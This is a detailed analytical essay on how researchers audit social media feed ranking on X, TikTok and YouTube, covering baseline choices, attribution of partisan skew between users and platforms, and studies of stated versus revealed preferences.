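An auditor who compares an account's ranked feed with its chronological feed attributes the chronological feed's content to the user and the difference between the feeds to the platform. This comparison can detect a shift that all users share. Morosini and colleagues made it for their AI-driven accounts on X in November 2024. Ranking amplified right-leaning content for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts and reduced left-leaning content for the right-leaning ones. If they had measured only the gap between the two groups' ranked feeds, any rightward shift common to both would have cancelled out.

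The main weakness of comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one is that the chronological feed has no out-of-network posts, meaning posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to Ye and colleagues, these made up about half of X's ranked feed in 2024, up from 37% in 2023. The feeds therefore differ both because the platform selects and reorders posts from followed accounts and because it adds out-of-network posts. An auditor can isolate the effect of selecting and reordering by removing the out-of-network posts before comparing, but the chronological feed has nothing to compare the added posts with.

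Chronological order isn't neutral either. *Auditing the audits*, which tests audit methods on a simulated version of Twitter, points out that it favours accounts that post often. If a user follows ten left-leaning accounts that post once a day and ten right-leaning accounts that post three times a day, the chronological feed is 75% right-leaning. A ranking that gave every account equal space would reduce that to 50%, and an auditor would report that ranking had moved the feed 25 percentage points to the left, although the user had chosen equally from both sides.

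With this baseline, the platform's share can be negative. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) assigned real Twitter users to either a chronological or a ranked feed. Those with the chronological feed saw news that was closer to their own politics and came from more extreme sources. News also made up 3.26% of their tweets, compared with 0.94% in the ranked feed. If the gap between two parties' feeds were 30 points in chronological order and 25 points with ranking, users' choices would account for 120% of the ranked gap and ranking for −20%. These percentages can't be read as parts of a whole, although the arithmetic is correct.

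### A random draw from the pool

The input bias that Kulshrestha and colleagues calculated for Twitter search separates the effect of ranking from all other influences, including some the user doesn't control. Someone who searches for Bernie Sanders chooses the query but not who tweets about him. Even a perfect measurement of ranking bias therefore leaves the user's share unknown.

The platform also helps decide which posts its feed will rank. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how the system that Twitter published in 2023 shortlisted about 1,500 posts each time someone opened the feed. About half came from followed accounts and the rest from strangers, whom Twitter found using its own maps of communities and connections. If an auditor compared the feed with a random draw from this shortlist, the platform's share would leave out Twitter's choice of strangers.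 Drawing from every post on the site instead would include that choice, but it would also count finding posts in the user's language as part of the platform's share.

The two draws can produce very different estimates. If 20% of all posts, 50% of the shortlist and 55% of the feed were co-partisan, the platform would have added 35 points measured against all posts, but 5 measured against the shortlist. Kulshrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when a system retrieves and ranks items in a single step. An auditor can then only compare one ranking with another, such as Google's with Bing's, and has to assume that both systems work from similar material.

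### Accounts with no follows or balanced follows

An account that follows nobody shows the platform's default, so an auditor might attribute any later change in its feed to the accounts it has since followed. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) applies a similar idea to the news videos YouTube recommended during France's 2022 presidential campaign. Its baseline is the first recommendation, when YouTube has no viewing history. At each of the next four steps, the audit relates the recommendation to the video watched just before it, to see whether YouTube reproduces, amplifies or corrects the initial pattern.

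This comparison is a good way to look for a partisan tilt, but a poor way to measure how much of a feed's one-sidedness comes from the user and how much from the platform. When a new account follows several Republicans and its feed changes, the change reflects both the user's choice and the platform's reaction to it, and the auditor would be attributing both to the user. The default feed is also ranked, and X may rank quite differently for an established user.

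Ye and colleagues used accounts with balanced follows as the baseline for strangers' posts. Comparing feeds against this baseline cancels out any tilt common to all of them. The auditor also has to decide what counts as balanced. Their balanced accounts followed only moderate outlets and the two presidential candidates, while the partisan accounts also followed strongly partisan outlets, so the two kinds of list differed in intensity as well as direction. A list of strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing outlets would be balanced too, and might well produce a different baseline.

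### Ranking by engagement alone

The remaining baseline is a model that ranks posts only by how likely people are to react to them. An auditor who uses it attributes to users whatever their reactions would produce, and only the rest to the platform.

*Auditing the audits* built such a model from volunteers' feeds and reactions, then used tweets from March 2023 to simulate two feeds for each of 6,363 French Twitter accounts over 15 days. One feed was chronological, and the other ranked tweets by the sum of their predicted chances of being liked and retweeted. Across all users, the ranked feed showed tweets by far-right members of parliament 69.6% more often than the chronological feed did, which looks like a partisan tilt.

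The results changed when the researchers split the users by their politics. Far-left users saw 42.2% more tweets from communist members and 30.8% fewer from members of Emmanuel Macron's centrist party. Users generally saw more of politicians who agreed with them, but far-left users also saw more of certain far-right members, who shared their hostility to elites. The national party figures that Huszár and colleagues reported for 2020 could have arisen in the same way, although a simulation can't show that they did.

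Whether users or the platform are responsible for this narrowing depends on the baseline. If the baseline is engagement, the users are responsible because their own reactions produce the narrowing, but if it is the chronological feed, the platform is responsible because the narrowing would disappear in chronological order. People who choose different baselines can therefore disagree about responsibility even if they accept all of the simulation's results.

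There is also no single way to rank by engagement, because the ranking depends on how much each reaction counts. Li and Gao describe predicting reactions as forecasting and weighting them as a judgement by the platform. In the 2023 code, a reply counted for 13.5, a retweet for 1 and a like for 0.5. In August 2026, X published weights that reduced a reply to 5. *Auditing the audits* counted likes and retweets equally and left replies out.

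The choice of popularity measure can reverse a result. When Kulshrestha and colleagues searched for Martin O'Malley, a Democratic candidate in 2015, Twitter's ranking moved the results 0.07 towards the Democrats. Sorting the same tweets by retweets would have barely moved them, and sorting by likes would have moved them 0.10. Twitter's ranking therefore favoured Democrats by 0.07 more than a ranking by retweets, but by 0.03 less than a ranking by likes.

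Likes also depend on what the platform has already shown people. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2025 version of their TikTok audit, and added models that used likes and comments per recommendation instead of raw totals. This adjusts for how often TikTok recommended a video, but not for who it was recommended to. A Republican video that TikTok shows mostly to Republicans will probably get more likes per recommendation than one it shows to everybody.

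### Splitting the gap between two accounts

An auditor can avoid choosing a baseline by asking a narrower question: how much of the gap between two accounts comes from items by the people they follow? Let *w* be the share of items on a page that come from followed accounts. The average score of the page is then

page average = *w* × average of followed sources + (1 − *w*) × average of the rest

If *w* is the same for both accounts, subtracting one page from the other gives

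total gap = *w* × gap among followed sources + (1 − *w*) × gap among the rest

In An and Joseph's audit of replies to Trump, *w* was about 0.095, the total gap about 0.10 and the gap among the rest about 0.025. The rest contributed 0.905 × 0.025, or 0.023, which leaves 0.077, or about 77% of the total gap, for followed accounts.

An and Joseph don't report this figure, which is reconstructed from rounded numbers. With a total gap of 10%, the ranges they give for *w* and for the gap among the rest put the share that came through follows between 73% and 82%. This fits the statement in their abstract that follows explain the gap "largely, although not entirely", but fits less well with a later passage that attributes the gap "almost exclusively" to followed accounts. The small differences in *w* between accounts could change the total gap by at most 1.1 points.

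The reconstruction also implies a gap among followed accounts of 0.077 ÷ 0.095, or 81 points. An and Joseph call this gap drastic but give no number for it in the text. 81 points is suspiciously wide, because the followed repliers would have to average about 10% Republican on one page and about 91% on the other, and a text classifier that is right 71% of the time would rarely give scores that extreme.

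One explanation is that An and Joseph meant relative percentages rather than percentage points. If about half of the repliers were Democrats, a 10% higher chance of seeing one would be a gap of 5 points, and the implied gap among followed accounts would fall to about 41 points. The share that came through follows would still be 77%, because halving both gaps doesn't change their ratio. That share is therefore more reliable than the 81-point gap used to calculate it.

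The result depends heavily on *w*. In the feeds that Ye and colleagues collected on X, followed accounts supplied 41% of posts for left-leaning accounts and 44% for right-leaning ones. If followed accounts supplied a similar share of a reply page, and the gaps of 81 and 2.5 points stayed the same, the total gap would be 36 points and 96% of it would come through follows, even though the users had not changed whom they followed.

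### When follows and the boost work together

Users don't set *w*. Followed accounts supplied about one reply in ten partly because Twitter boosted them, and the gap formula includes that boost in the effect of follows.

In an invented example, half of the strangers' replies on every page come from Republicans. Republicans write 10% of the replies from people one account follows and 90% of the replies from people another account follows. Followed accounts write 12.5% of the replies on each page with the boost and 1.25% without it. The Republican share of replies therefore differs between the two accounts' pages by 10 percentage points with the boost and by 1 point without it.

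| Republican share of replies | Boost off | Boost on |
|---|---|---|
| Account that follows Democrats | 49.5% | 45% |
| Account that follows Republicans | 50.5% | 55% |
| Gap | 1 point | 10 points |

The formula would attribute all 10 points to followed accounts, because the strangers' replies don't differ. But follows alone produce only 1 point. The boost alone produces none, because two accounts that followed the same people would see the same page as each other with or without the boost. The other 9 points appear only when the accounts follow different people and the boost is on, so they come from the combination.

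If an auditor introduces the follows first and then the boost, the follows add 1 point and the boost adds 9. If the boost comes first, it adds nothing and the follows then add 10. Both orders describe the same table correctly, but the user's share is 10% in the first and 100% in the second. People who attribute the effect to users' choices and people who blame the platform can therefore each pick the order that supports their view.

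A standard compromise comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order:

follows = (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5 points

boost = (9 + 0) ÷ 2 = 4.5 points

The two parts add up to 10 and no longer depend on the order. But the method achieves this by splitting the shared 9 points equally, which the data don't require.

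The answer also depends on how many factors the auditor counts. Readers can turn off the boost by sorting replies by newest, so leaving them in ranked order could be a third factor. The 9 points then require all three factors, and each gets 3, which brings the total for follows to 4. The user's share is 7 points if leaving the order alone is the user's act, and 4 if it is the result of a default that the platform chose.

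Dividing the gap this way doesn't establish who is responsible for it. All 10 points would disappear without the different follows, and 9 would disappear without the boost, so most of the gap depends on both. A defender of the platform can argue that following people is a request to hear from them, and that the boost merely carries it out. A critic can answer that the user asked to see those people's posts in a feed, not at the top of the replies to somebody else. They disagree about what a follow means and about who could have foreseen the result.

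### Follows and ranking in the 2022 midterms

Duskin and colleagues' audit of Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections provides real tables of this kind. For the average leaning of authors, follows account for nearly all of the gap in either order of subtraction.

Election rumours were different. Duskin and colleagues counted the sessions in which an account saw at least one tweet about a false, misleading or uncorroborated story about the election:

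| Follow network | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.2% | 28.3% |

A left-leaning account's chronological feed and a right-leaning account's ranked feed differ by 25.8 points. Switching to the right-leaning account's follows first adds 11.7 points, and then turning on ranking adds 14.2. Turning on ranking first subtracts 2.1 points, and then switching the follows adds 27.9. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley's method does, attributes 19.8 points to follows and 6.0 to ranking.

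Duskin and colleagues conclude that follow networks influenced exposure to rumours more than ranking did, but this depends on whether effects are measured in odds, as in their regression, or in percentage points. In chronological feeds, having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one multiplied the odds of seeing a rumour by more than six, while ranking multiplied a right-leaning account's odds by about 2.4. In percentage points, ranking had a larger effect on right-leaning accounts (14.2) than follows had in chronological feeds (11.7).

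Each of these two groups had only five accounts, and the fall for left-leaning accounts, from six sessions to one, could easily be chance. The doubling for right-leaning accounts, from 34 sessions to 68, is stronger evidence.

Even the size of the combined effect depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. Ranking reduced the share of sessions with a link to an unreliable website from 28.8% to 5.8% for left-leaning accounts and from 92.5% to 27.1% for right-leaning ones. The drop in percentage points was almost three times as large for the right-leaning accounts, but the proportional drop was slightly larger for the left-leaning ones (80% compared with 71%).

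### An experiment for each quantity

Much of the disagreement comes from using an experiment that measures one quantity as evidence about another. Each quantity needs its own design:

| Quantity | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Effect of ranking on a fixed follow list | Open the same account's ranked and chronological feeds together, as Duskin and colleagues did |
| Effect of follows under the current ranking | Give different follow lists to otherwise identical accounts, as An and Joseph did |
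| Effect of follows without ranking | Give those accounts chronological feeds or replies sorted by newest |
| Combined effect of follows and ranking | Run all four combinations and compare the two gaps |
| Effect of the boost alone | Switch off that one rule for a random group of users |
| Response to one detail of a user's profile | Change that detail and keep behaviour the same, as Morosini and colleagues did |
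| Effect of ranking on whom people follow | Turn ranking on for random users and wait, as Gauthier and colleagues did |

Morosini and colleagues explain why comparing two different users can't replace the sixth experiment. If a young progressive and an older conservative see different feeds, the platform may be responding to their ages or to what they like and follow. The researchers therefore gave accounts with the same persona different stated ages, genders or locations. These changes made little difference on average, but about twice as many effects were statistically significant as chance would produce. The same change could increase a type of content for one persona and reduce it for another, so here too the platform's effect depended on the user.

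Only a platform can switch off a single rule for real users, but outsiders can do so in a simulation. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 version of X's ranking and varied how it combines predicted reactions. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, with separate settings for what users see and how they react. In their simulated interventions, changing recommendations altered the structure of the debate more than changing behaviour did. Such a result depends on the size of each change, because a large change to recommendations will naturally do more than a small change to behaviour.

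Auditors could also measure the reply boost directly, without the platform's help. They could list 200 people who often reply to a politician and randomly split the list in half. One simulated account would follow the first half, and an otherwise identical account would follow the second. Popularity would no longer distort the result, because each person's replies would be equally popular when viewed from either account.

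If people appeared on 5% of pages for the account that followed them and on 0.5% for the account that didn't, following them would have made them appear ten times as often. An auditor could then estimate that *w* would fall from 9.5% to about 1% without that boost, and use the lower figure in the gap formula to estimate the effect of follows alone.

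## Whether clicks, watching and replies count as the user's choice

An auditor who measures how much of a feed's one-sidedness comes from the user's follows and how much from ranking must also decide whether reactions count as the user's choice. Suppose a woman replies angrily to every post by a senator she despises, and her feed then opens with his posts every morning. Those who attribute this to her choices can say that she keeps choosing to read and answer him, while those who attribute it to ranking can say that she was objecting to his posts and the platform treated her objections as requests for more.

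### What behaviour shows about people's wishes

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report. Smitha Milli and colleagues note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists usually give more weight to revealed preferences, because what people say may not predict what they do and survey answers can reflect what people think the researchers want to hear. For example, someone may say in a survey that they want serious foreign reporting but never open any.

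In Twitter's own tests, people also spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. X users can switch ranking off, but three-quarters of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' sample had not. This is limited evidence that they prefer the ranked feed, because it is the default and people tend to keep defaults.

The opposing argument is that a reaction can be quick, automatic or hostile. People look up when someone shouts in a restaurant, but that doesn't mean they enjoy the shouting. Some psychologists suspect that rankings trained on fast reactions reproduce biases that people would correct if they stopped to think. If so, the posts people would pick deliberately should differ from the posts that get the most engagement.

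Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested this with news articles. They had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they ideally would want to, then trained models on these ratings to predict both kinds of preference. Next, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts, and each received one recommendation from ten articles they had not seen. The researchers chose it by the person's predicted actual preference, by their predicted ideal preference, or at random.

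For 2,504 people, the two predictions matched different articles. Of those who got the article matching their actual preference, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those who got the one matching their ideal preference. The actual-preference group also enjoyed the article more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But the ideal-preference group felt better off after reading (3.91 against 3.20) and was slightly more inclined to use the service again.

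Each side of the dispute can find some support in this result, since people did enjoy the articles they were drawn to. But Khambatta and colleagues predicted both preferences from the same behaviour, which is more awkward for the revealed-preference side. The researchers had to decide what to predict from participants' reactions, so the reactions alone didn't determine which articles to recommend. A platform makes the same decision when it designs a ranking. However, the experiment covered all kinds of news, and a typical conflict, between personal finance tips and a paternity scandal, had little to do with party politics.

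### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. Many took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds. Efstratiou and colleagues later reanalysed the same feeds.

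For each tweet, participants said how angry the author seemed, whether the tweet was political, and whether it expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, which audits that use only the chronological feed as a baseline don't measure. Someone may follow a senator purely for the angry tweets, but following the account doesn't show that preference. A ranked feed that is angrier than the chronological one could therefore still be the feed the person wants.

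An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. People also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets that ranking had selected.

People liked the ranked feed slightly more overall, but they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed. The averages were 0.47 and 0.52, on a scale where "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Milli and colleagues conclude that Twitter's ranking served users' revealed preferences but not their stated ones, particularly in politics.

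The difference is real but small, about the same as if people had changed one "yes" to "indifferent" for every 15 political tweets. Both averages are close to halfway between "indifferent" and "yes", so participants wanted much of what Twitter showed them. The result counts against the claim that ranking improves people's political feeds by their own standards, but it doesn't show that people disliked those feeds.

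### A feed built from what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. They also tried a variant that subtracted half a point from the ratings of hostile tweets. Because ratings were whole numbers, this penalty mostly broke ties, and a hostile tweet that someone wanted to see still ranked above a tweet they were indifferent to.

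*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives the effects in standard deviations, which here measure how much the chronological feeds differed from person to person. All the figures are relative to the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
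| Strength of partisan leaning | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The large figures in the bottom row are expected because the researchers built the feeds from those same answers. The fall in anger and hostility is more informative. Ranking by stated preference removed most of the increase that Twitter's ranking had produced.

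But it did so by making the feed more agreeable. Of the three main feeds, the one based on stated preferences had the largest share of co-partisan tweets and the smallest share of cross-partisan ones. People evidently minded attacks on the other side much less than attacks on their own. The stated-preference feed cut attacks on the reader's own side but barely changed attacks on the other side, which made up 34% of political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed.

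The feed closest to what users said they wanted was also the most one-sided, which weakens the case for blaming filter bubbles on engagement. The variant with the tie-break halved the share of posts attacking the reader's opponents, to 17%. According to Milli and colleagues, it satisfied users' stated preferences just as well without showing them more of their own side.

The experiment probably understates what a platform could do with stated preferences. The two original feeds shared 2.35 tweets on average, so each person had fewer than 18 different tweets to choose from, and the new feed had to keep ten of them. Half of the original tweets came from Twitter's engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them.

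The question may also have favoured agreeable tweets, because people rated one tweet at a time and could not say that they wanted some disagreement in their feed as a whole. Someone can want a feed with tweets from both parties and still answer "no" to most tweets from the other party.

Platforms already collect some stated preferences through short surveys and "show less" buttons. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many companies use predicted survey answers in ranking and that this can increase the number of users who stay. Surveys are rarer than clicks, so their answers are harder to predict. Platforms still rank mainly by engagement, partly for that reason and partly because advertising revenue depends on how long people stay.

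### Followed accounts and amplified posts on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead of individual posts. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, security and tolerance, and installed an extension that saved both of their feeds. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed.

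For each person, the researchers ranked the 19 values in two ways, by how important the person said each value was and by how often it appeared in posts from accounts the person followed. The correlation between the rankings is +1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It averaged +0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that expressed values they shared. There was no difference between the parties.

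Epstein and colleagues then looked at which posts from those same accounts X was more likely to put in the ranked feed. The correlation between people's values and the values X amplified was −0.15. They also measured the values in the posts that participants reacted to over the next 24 hours:

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | +0.30 | +0.30 |
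| Reposts | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Likes | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | +0.06 |
| Posts X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, but replies did not. Replies were only 6.8% of reactions, yet the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If those weights applied to the reactions in this sample, replies would make up between half and two-thirds of the weighted total, depending on how many of the other reactions were reposts. Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend them and X's ranking then shows them more such posts.

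Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) makes the stronger claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support that, because people gave most of their reactions to posts that matched their values. The argument depends on giving a lot of weight to the small minority of replies.

The study is observational, and the evidence on replies is thin. The 961 reactions that the researchers could analyse came from only 149 people and seem to include about 65 replies, split between two parties. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback loop still needs an experimental test and more data.

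It's also not clear that X was responding to each person's behaviour. From their description of the calculation, Epstein and colleagues appear to have compared every user with a single set of amplification figures, estimated across the whole sample. Those figures show that X favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and held back posts about caring and concern for other people. If Democrats give tradition a lower priority than Republicans do, they would have a more negative correlation with those figures even if X ranked posts the same way for everyone. That would be closer to a partisan tilt than to a feedback loop driven by individual users' anger.

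A second, preregistered study found a similar figure for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (+0.04). The evidence for a party difference is therefore stronger than the evidence that X's ranking worked against Republicans' values.

Epstein and colleagues found that participants' own likes and reposts matched their values better than a post's total likes and reposts from everyone on X did. These totals also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If X's ranking relies on such totals, part of what a Democrat sees reflects strangers' choices, and neither "the user's preference" nor "the platform's decision" describes that part very well.

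Participants didn't realise how far the ranking departed from their values. The values they thought X amplified correlated positively with their own, at +0.16 for Republicans and +0.03 for Democrats. This weakens the argument that people endorse the ranked feed by continuing to use it, because participants seem to have misunderstood what it amplified.

X gave no formal response to the study. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied in a post on 18 August 2026 that the finding was "no longer true". But he conceded that reply predictions had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger, and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said X had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving extra weight in July to predicted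 replies on friends' posts.

Bier's admission is in some ways better evidence for the feedback loop than the 65 replies, because he had access to X's own data. But he published no figures for the improvement, and Engadget's writer had not noticed one.

### Why this is close to the opposite of a filter bubble

On X in autumn 2024, ranking moved people's feeds further from their values, the opposite of what would happen in a filter bubble. The angry replier from the start of this section sees more of her opponents than she would in a chronological feed, although probably the ones she finds most infuriating.

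Her feed could still have been one-sided. If someone follows mostly like-minded accounts, a ranking can favour the posts they agree with least and still produce a feed they mostly agree with. Values also don't reliably indicate party. A post that expresses tradition might be a grandmother's recipe, so a Democrat who sees more such posts isn't necessarily seeing more posts from Republicans.

Milli and colleagues measured party directly. The earlier version of their paper reports that 48% of political tweets in the chronological feed came from the user's own side and 11% from the other side, compared with 50% and 16% in the ranked feed. Ranking increased the share from the other side more than the share from the user's own side, mostly by displacing moderate tweets. The researchers concluded that they had found no filter bubble.

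That average may reflect a partisan tilt instead, because 77% of the participants leaned left. Suppose ranking gave every user, left or right, 6.3 points more right-leaning tweets and 0.7 points more left-leaning ones. Cross-partisan tweets would rise by 6.3 points for the left-leaning users and 0.7 points for the right-leaning users, and the average would be

0.77 × 6.3 + 0.23 × 0.7 = 5.0 points

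The same sum for co-partisan tweets gives 0.77 × 0.7 + 0.23 × 6.3 = 2.0 points. Both totals match the reported changes exactly. The figures are therefore good evidence that Twitter's ranking wasn't narrowing the average participant's feed, but they can't show that it was broadening the feeds of people on both sides.

Ranking by stated values could bring the filter bubble back. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reorders a feed according to values the user selects. The resulting order was almost uncorrelated with the engagement ranking (0.06), meaning the two agreed on the order of about 53 of every 100 pairs of posts. Epstein, who worked on both projects, told the news site 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers of values, although he guessed that many people care about seeing a range of views.

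### TikTok accounts that only liked what they agreed with

If replies explain why X's ranking ran against people's values, a user who never argues should get a different result. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 simulated accounts that never argued. Each account had a topic and usually one side of it, such as supporting or opposing vaccination. It searched for the topic, watched 25 videos that matched its view, and then browsed TikTok's recommendations for about an hour a day. When a language model identified a video as a match, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. The account skipped all other videos after a second or two.

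In September 2025, 32 of these accounts trained on a single polarising topic and ran for 15 days. They also watched and liked cooking videos whenever TikTok offered them, as a neutral interest. There were eight accounts for each topic, and the number of videos TikTok showed them differed enormously:

| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts |
|---|---|
| American politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
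| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

The political feeds changed fastest. After the first day, politics and cooking together quickly grew to 60–80% of the videos, with cooking at about a quarter. The flat-earth accounts got more and more flat-earth videos until cooking overtook them after about five days. In the vaccination and climate change feeds, cooking gradually took over, although the accounts had started with no cooking videos.

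These accounts followed the same rules but got very different feeds, which suggests that users' behaviour alone doesn't determine what they see. Popularity doesn't explain the whole difference, since Pecher and colleagues found that the leading hashtags for politics and vaccination had similar numbers of uses. TikTok may restrict or demote topics prone to misinformation. An account can like only what TikTok shows it. After a few days, the vaccination accounts had a record full of cooking videos, partly because TikTok had shown them little else to like.

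Most of the political videos came from the side the account had been trained on, with an occasional one from the other side. TikTok's ranking made the political feeds one-sided almost at once, and the balance didn't drift during the 15 days. This looks much more like a filter bubble than the results from X do. It also fits the idea that the kind of reaction matters, since these accounts never replied to anyone in anger.

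In January 2026, the researchers tested four more accounts, which watched and liked political videos from both sides for nine days. On a scale from +1 (all videos supporting Donald Trump and the right) to −1 (all opposing them), their feeds began at about −0.7 and ended at about −0.8. If the score is the share of supporting videos minus the share of opposing ones, about 85% of the political videos opposed Trump and the right at the start, and about 90% did at the end. The accounts had expressed no preference between the sides, so user preference can't explain the lean under either definition.

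The result is also the opposite of the Republican skew that Ibrahim and colleagues found on TikTok in 2024. Pecher and colleagues think the news at the time may explain this. Trump was by then in office, and a sitting president attracts criticism. The study used only four accounts over nine days, so its result is weak evidence about TikTok's ranking in general.

The audit can't show whether TikTok's ranking treats deliberate reactions, such as likes, differently from passive watching, because the accounts watched, liked and bookmarked the same videos. An auditor could separate the two by having an account watch one side's videos to the end without liking them, and like the other side's without finishing them. If the feed then showed more videos from the side the account had watched, TikTok would be giving more weight to watching than to liking.

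### Which definition of choice each position needs

The position that users' choices explain most of the one-sidedness needs only a narrow definition of choice, in which only deliberate acts such as following an account count. Epstein and colleagues' results support the position under this definition, since the accounts people followed shared their values and the ranking didn't increase the match. If every click and reply counted too, supporters of this position could attribute nearly the whole feed to the user. But then the senator's posts would be as much the angry woman's choice as her friends' posts are, and hardly any ranking based on behaviour could count as the platform's doing.

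Evidence that ranking adds a partisan tilt doesn't depend on a definition of user choice when it comes from simulated accounts that follow nobody and react to nothing, like the blank ones in Ye and colleagues' 2024 audit of X. Evidence from real users does. If Democrats see more Republican posts because they argue with Republicans, the tilt can be attributed to the platform only if a reply doesn't count as a request for more. There is a fairly strong case that it doesn't, because the user decides to reply but the platform decides to weight a reply as heavily as 27 likes.

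The position that ranking changes users' choices needs the most demanding definition of a user's own choice, because ranking can prompt even a deliberate act such as following an account. Its supporters could say that a choice is the user's own only if they would have made it under a different ranking. Taken strictly, this excludes too many choices, because friends, newspapers and luck also affect which accounts people come across. A more workable standard is whether people endorse the choice when they think about it. By this standard, someone who follows an activist they found through the ranked feed, and is glad they did, has made their own choice even though ranking caused it.

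Researchers could apply that standard by repeating Gauthier and colleagues' experiment and asking participants at the end which of their new follows they want to keep. If participants wanted to drop most of the activists they had started following, those follows would be hard to describe as their preference. If they wanted to keep them, ranking would still have changed their feeds, but critics of ranking would need a different reason to object.

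## Whether simulated accounts show what real people see

Researchers decide whom a simulated account follows and what it clicks, which avoids the argument over what counts as a user's choice. But no real person behaves quite like a simulated account. A typical one is a few weeks old, follows little besides politics and never stops to look at a friend's photos. If ranking responds to these differences, an audit's findings may be accurate for its own accounts but not apply to real users.

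Anyone who dislikes an audit's result can object that simulated accounts differ from real ones. The objection is convincing only if the critic can say whether a particular difference makes the audit overstate or understate the effect it measures, and that varies from one difference to the next.

### Auditing a platform built for the purpose

Auditors normally can't check their results against what all users actually see, because only the platform has everyone's feeds. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti simulated a version of Twitter so that they could make this check. They calculated a chronological and a ranked feed for every simulated user, which told them how much the two differed, and then tested how closely an audit would estimate that difference. They varied how many accounts a simulated user follows and how many tweets it reads per session, two settings that auditors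 usually pick arbitrarily.

One of their measures was the median age of the tweets in each feed:

| Audit setting | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Realistic follow lists | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Reads 10 tweets | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Reads 50 tweets | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours |

Accounts that follow few others make ranking look weaker than it is. In the first row the ranked tweets are 1.7 times as old as the chronological ones, but with realistic follow lists they are almost six times as old. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round for the variety of authors, but its figures and its discussion agree that the difference grows with the number of follows.)

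Short sessions can overstate how much ranking reduces the variety of authors in a feed. In the first ten tweets, the ranked feed had 40% less variety of authors than the chronological feed, compared with 30% less at realistic session lengths.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain both errors. If the followed accounts have posted *N* tweets and the user reads *L* of them, the two feeds must share at least

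minimum overlap = 2*L* − *N*

tweets, or none if the result is negative. Someone who reads 30 tweets out of 40 will see at least 20 of the same ones whichever feed they open. If 1,000 are available, the two feeds may have nothing in common.

The partisan accounts that Ye and colleagues ran on X in 2024 each followed only 14 accounts, whereas three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150. The algorithm therefore had few posts from followed accounts to choose from, although more than half of the posts in those feeds came from accounts they didn't follow. Milli and colleagues studied real people's feeds but recorded only the first ten tweets, while the median desktop session was 30 tweets. They probably found a larger difference between the ranked and chronological feeds than people would see over a whole session.

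The simulation is also limited because it contained no posts from strangers and its ranking didn't learn between sessions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested these two settings on the age of tweets and the variety of authors, not on politics. Feeds that share most of their tweets must have similar politics too, so the error should have the same direction for politics, but its size may differ.

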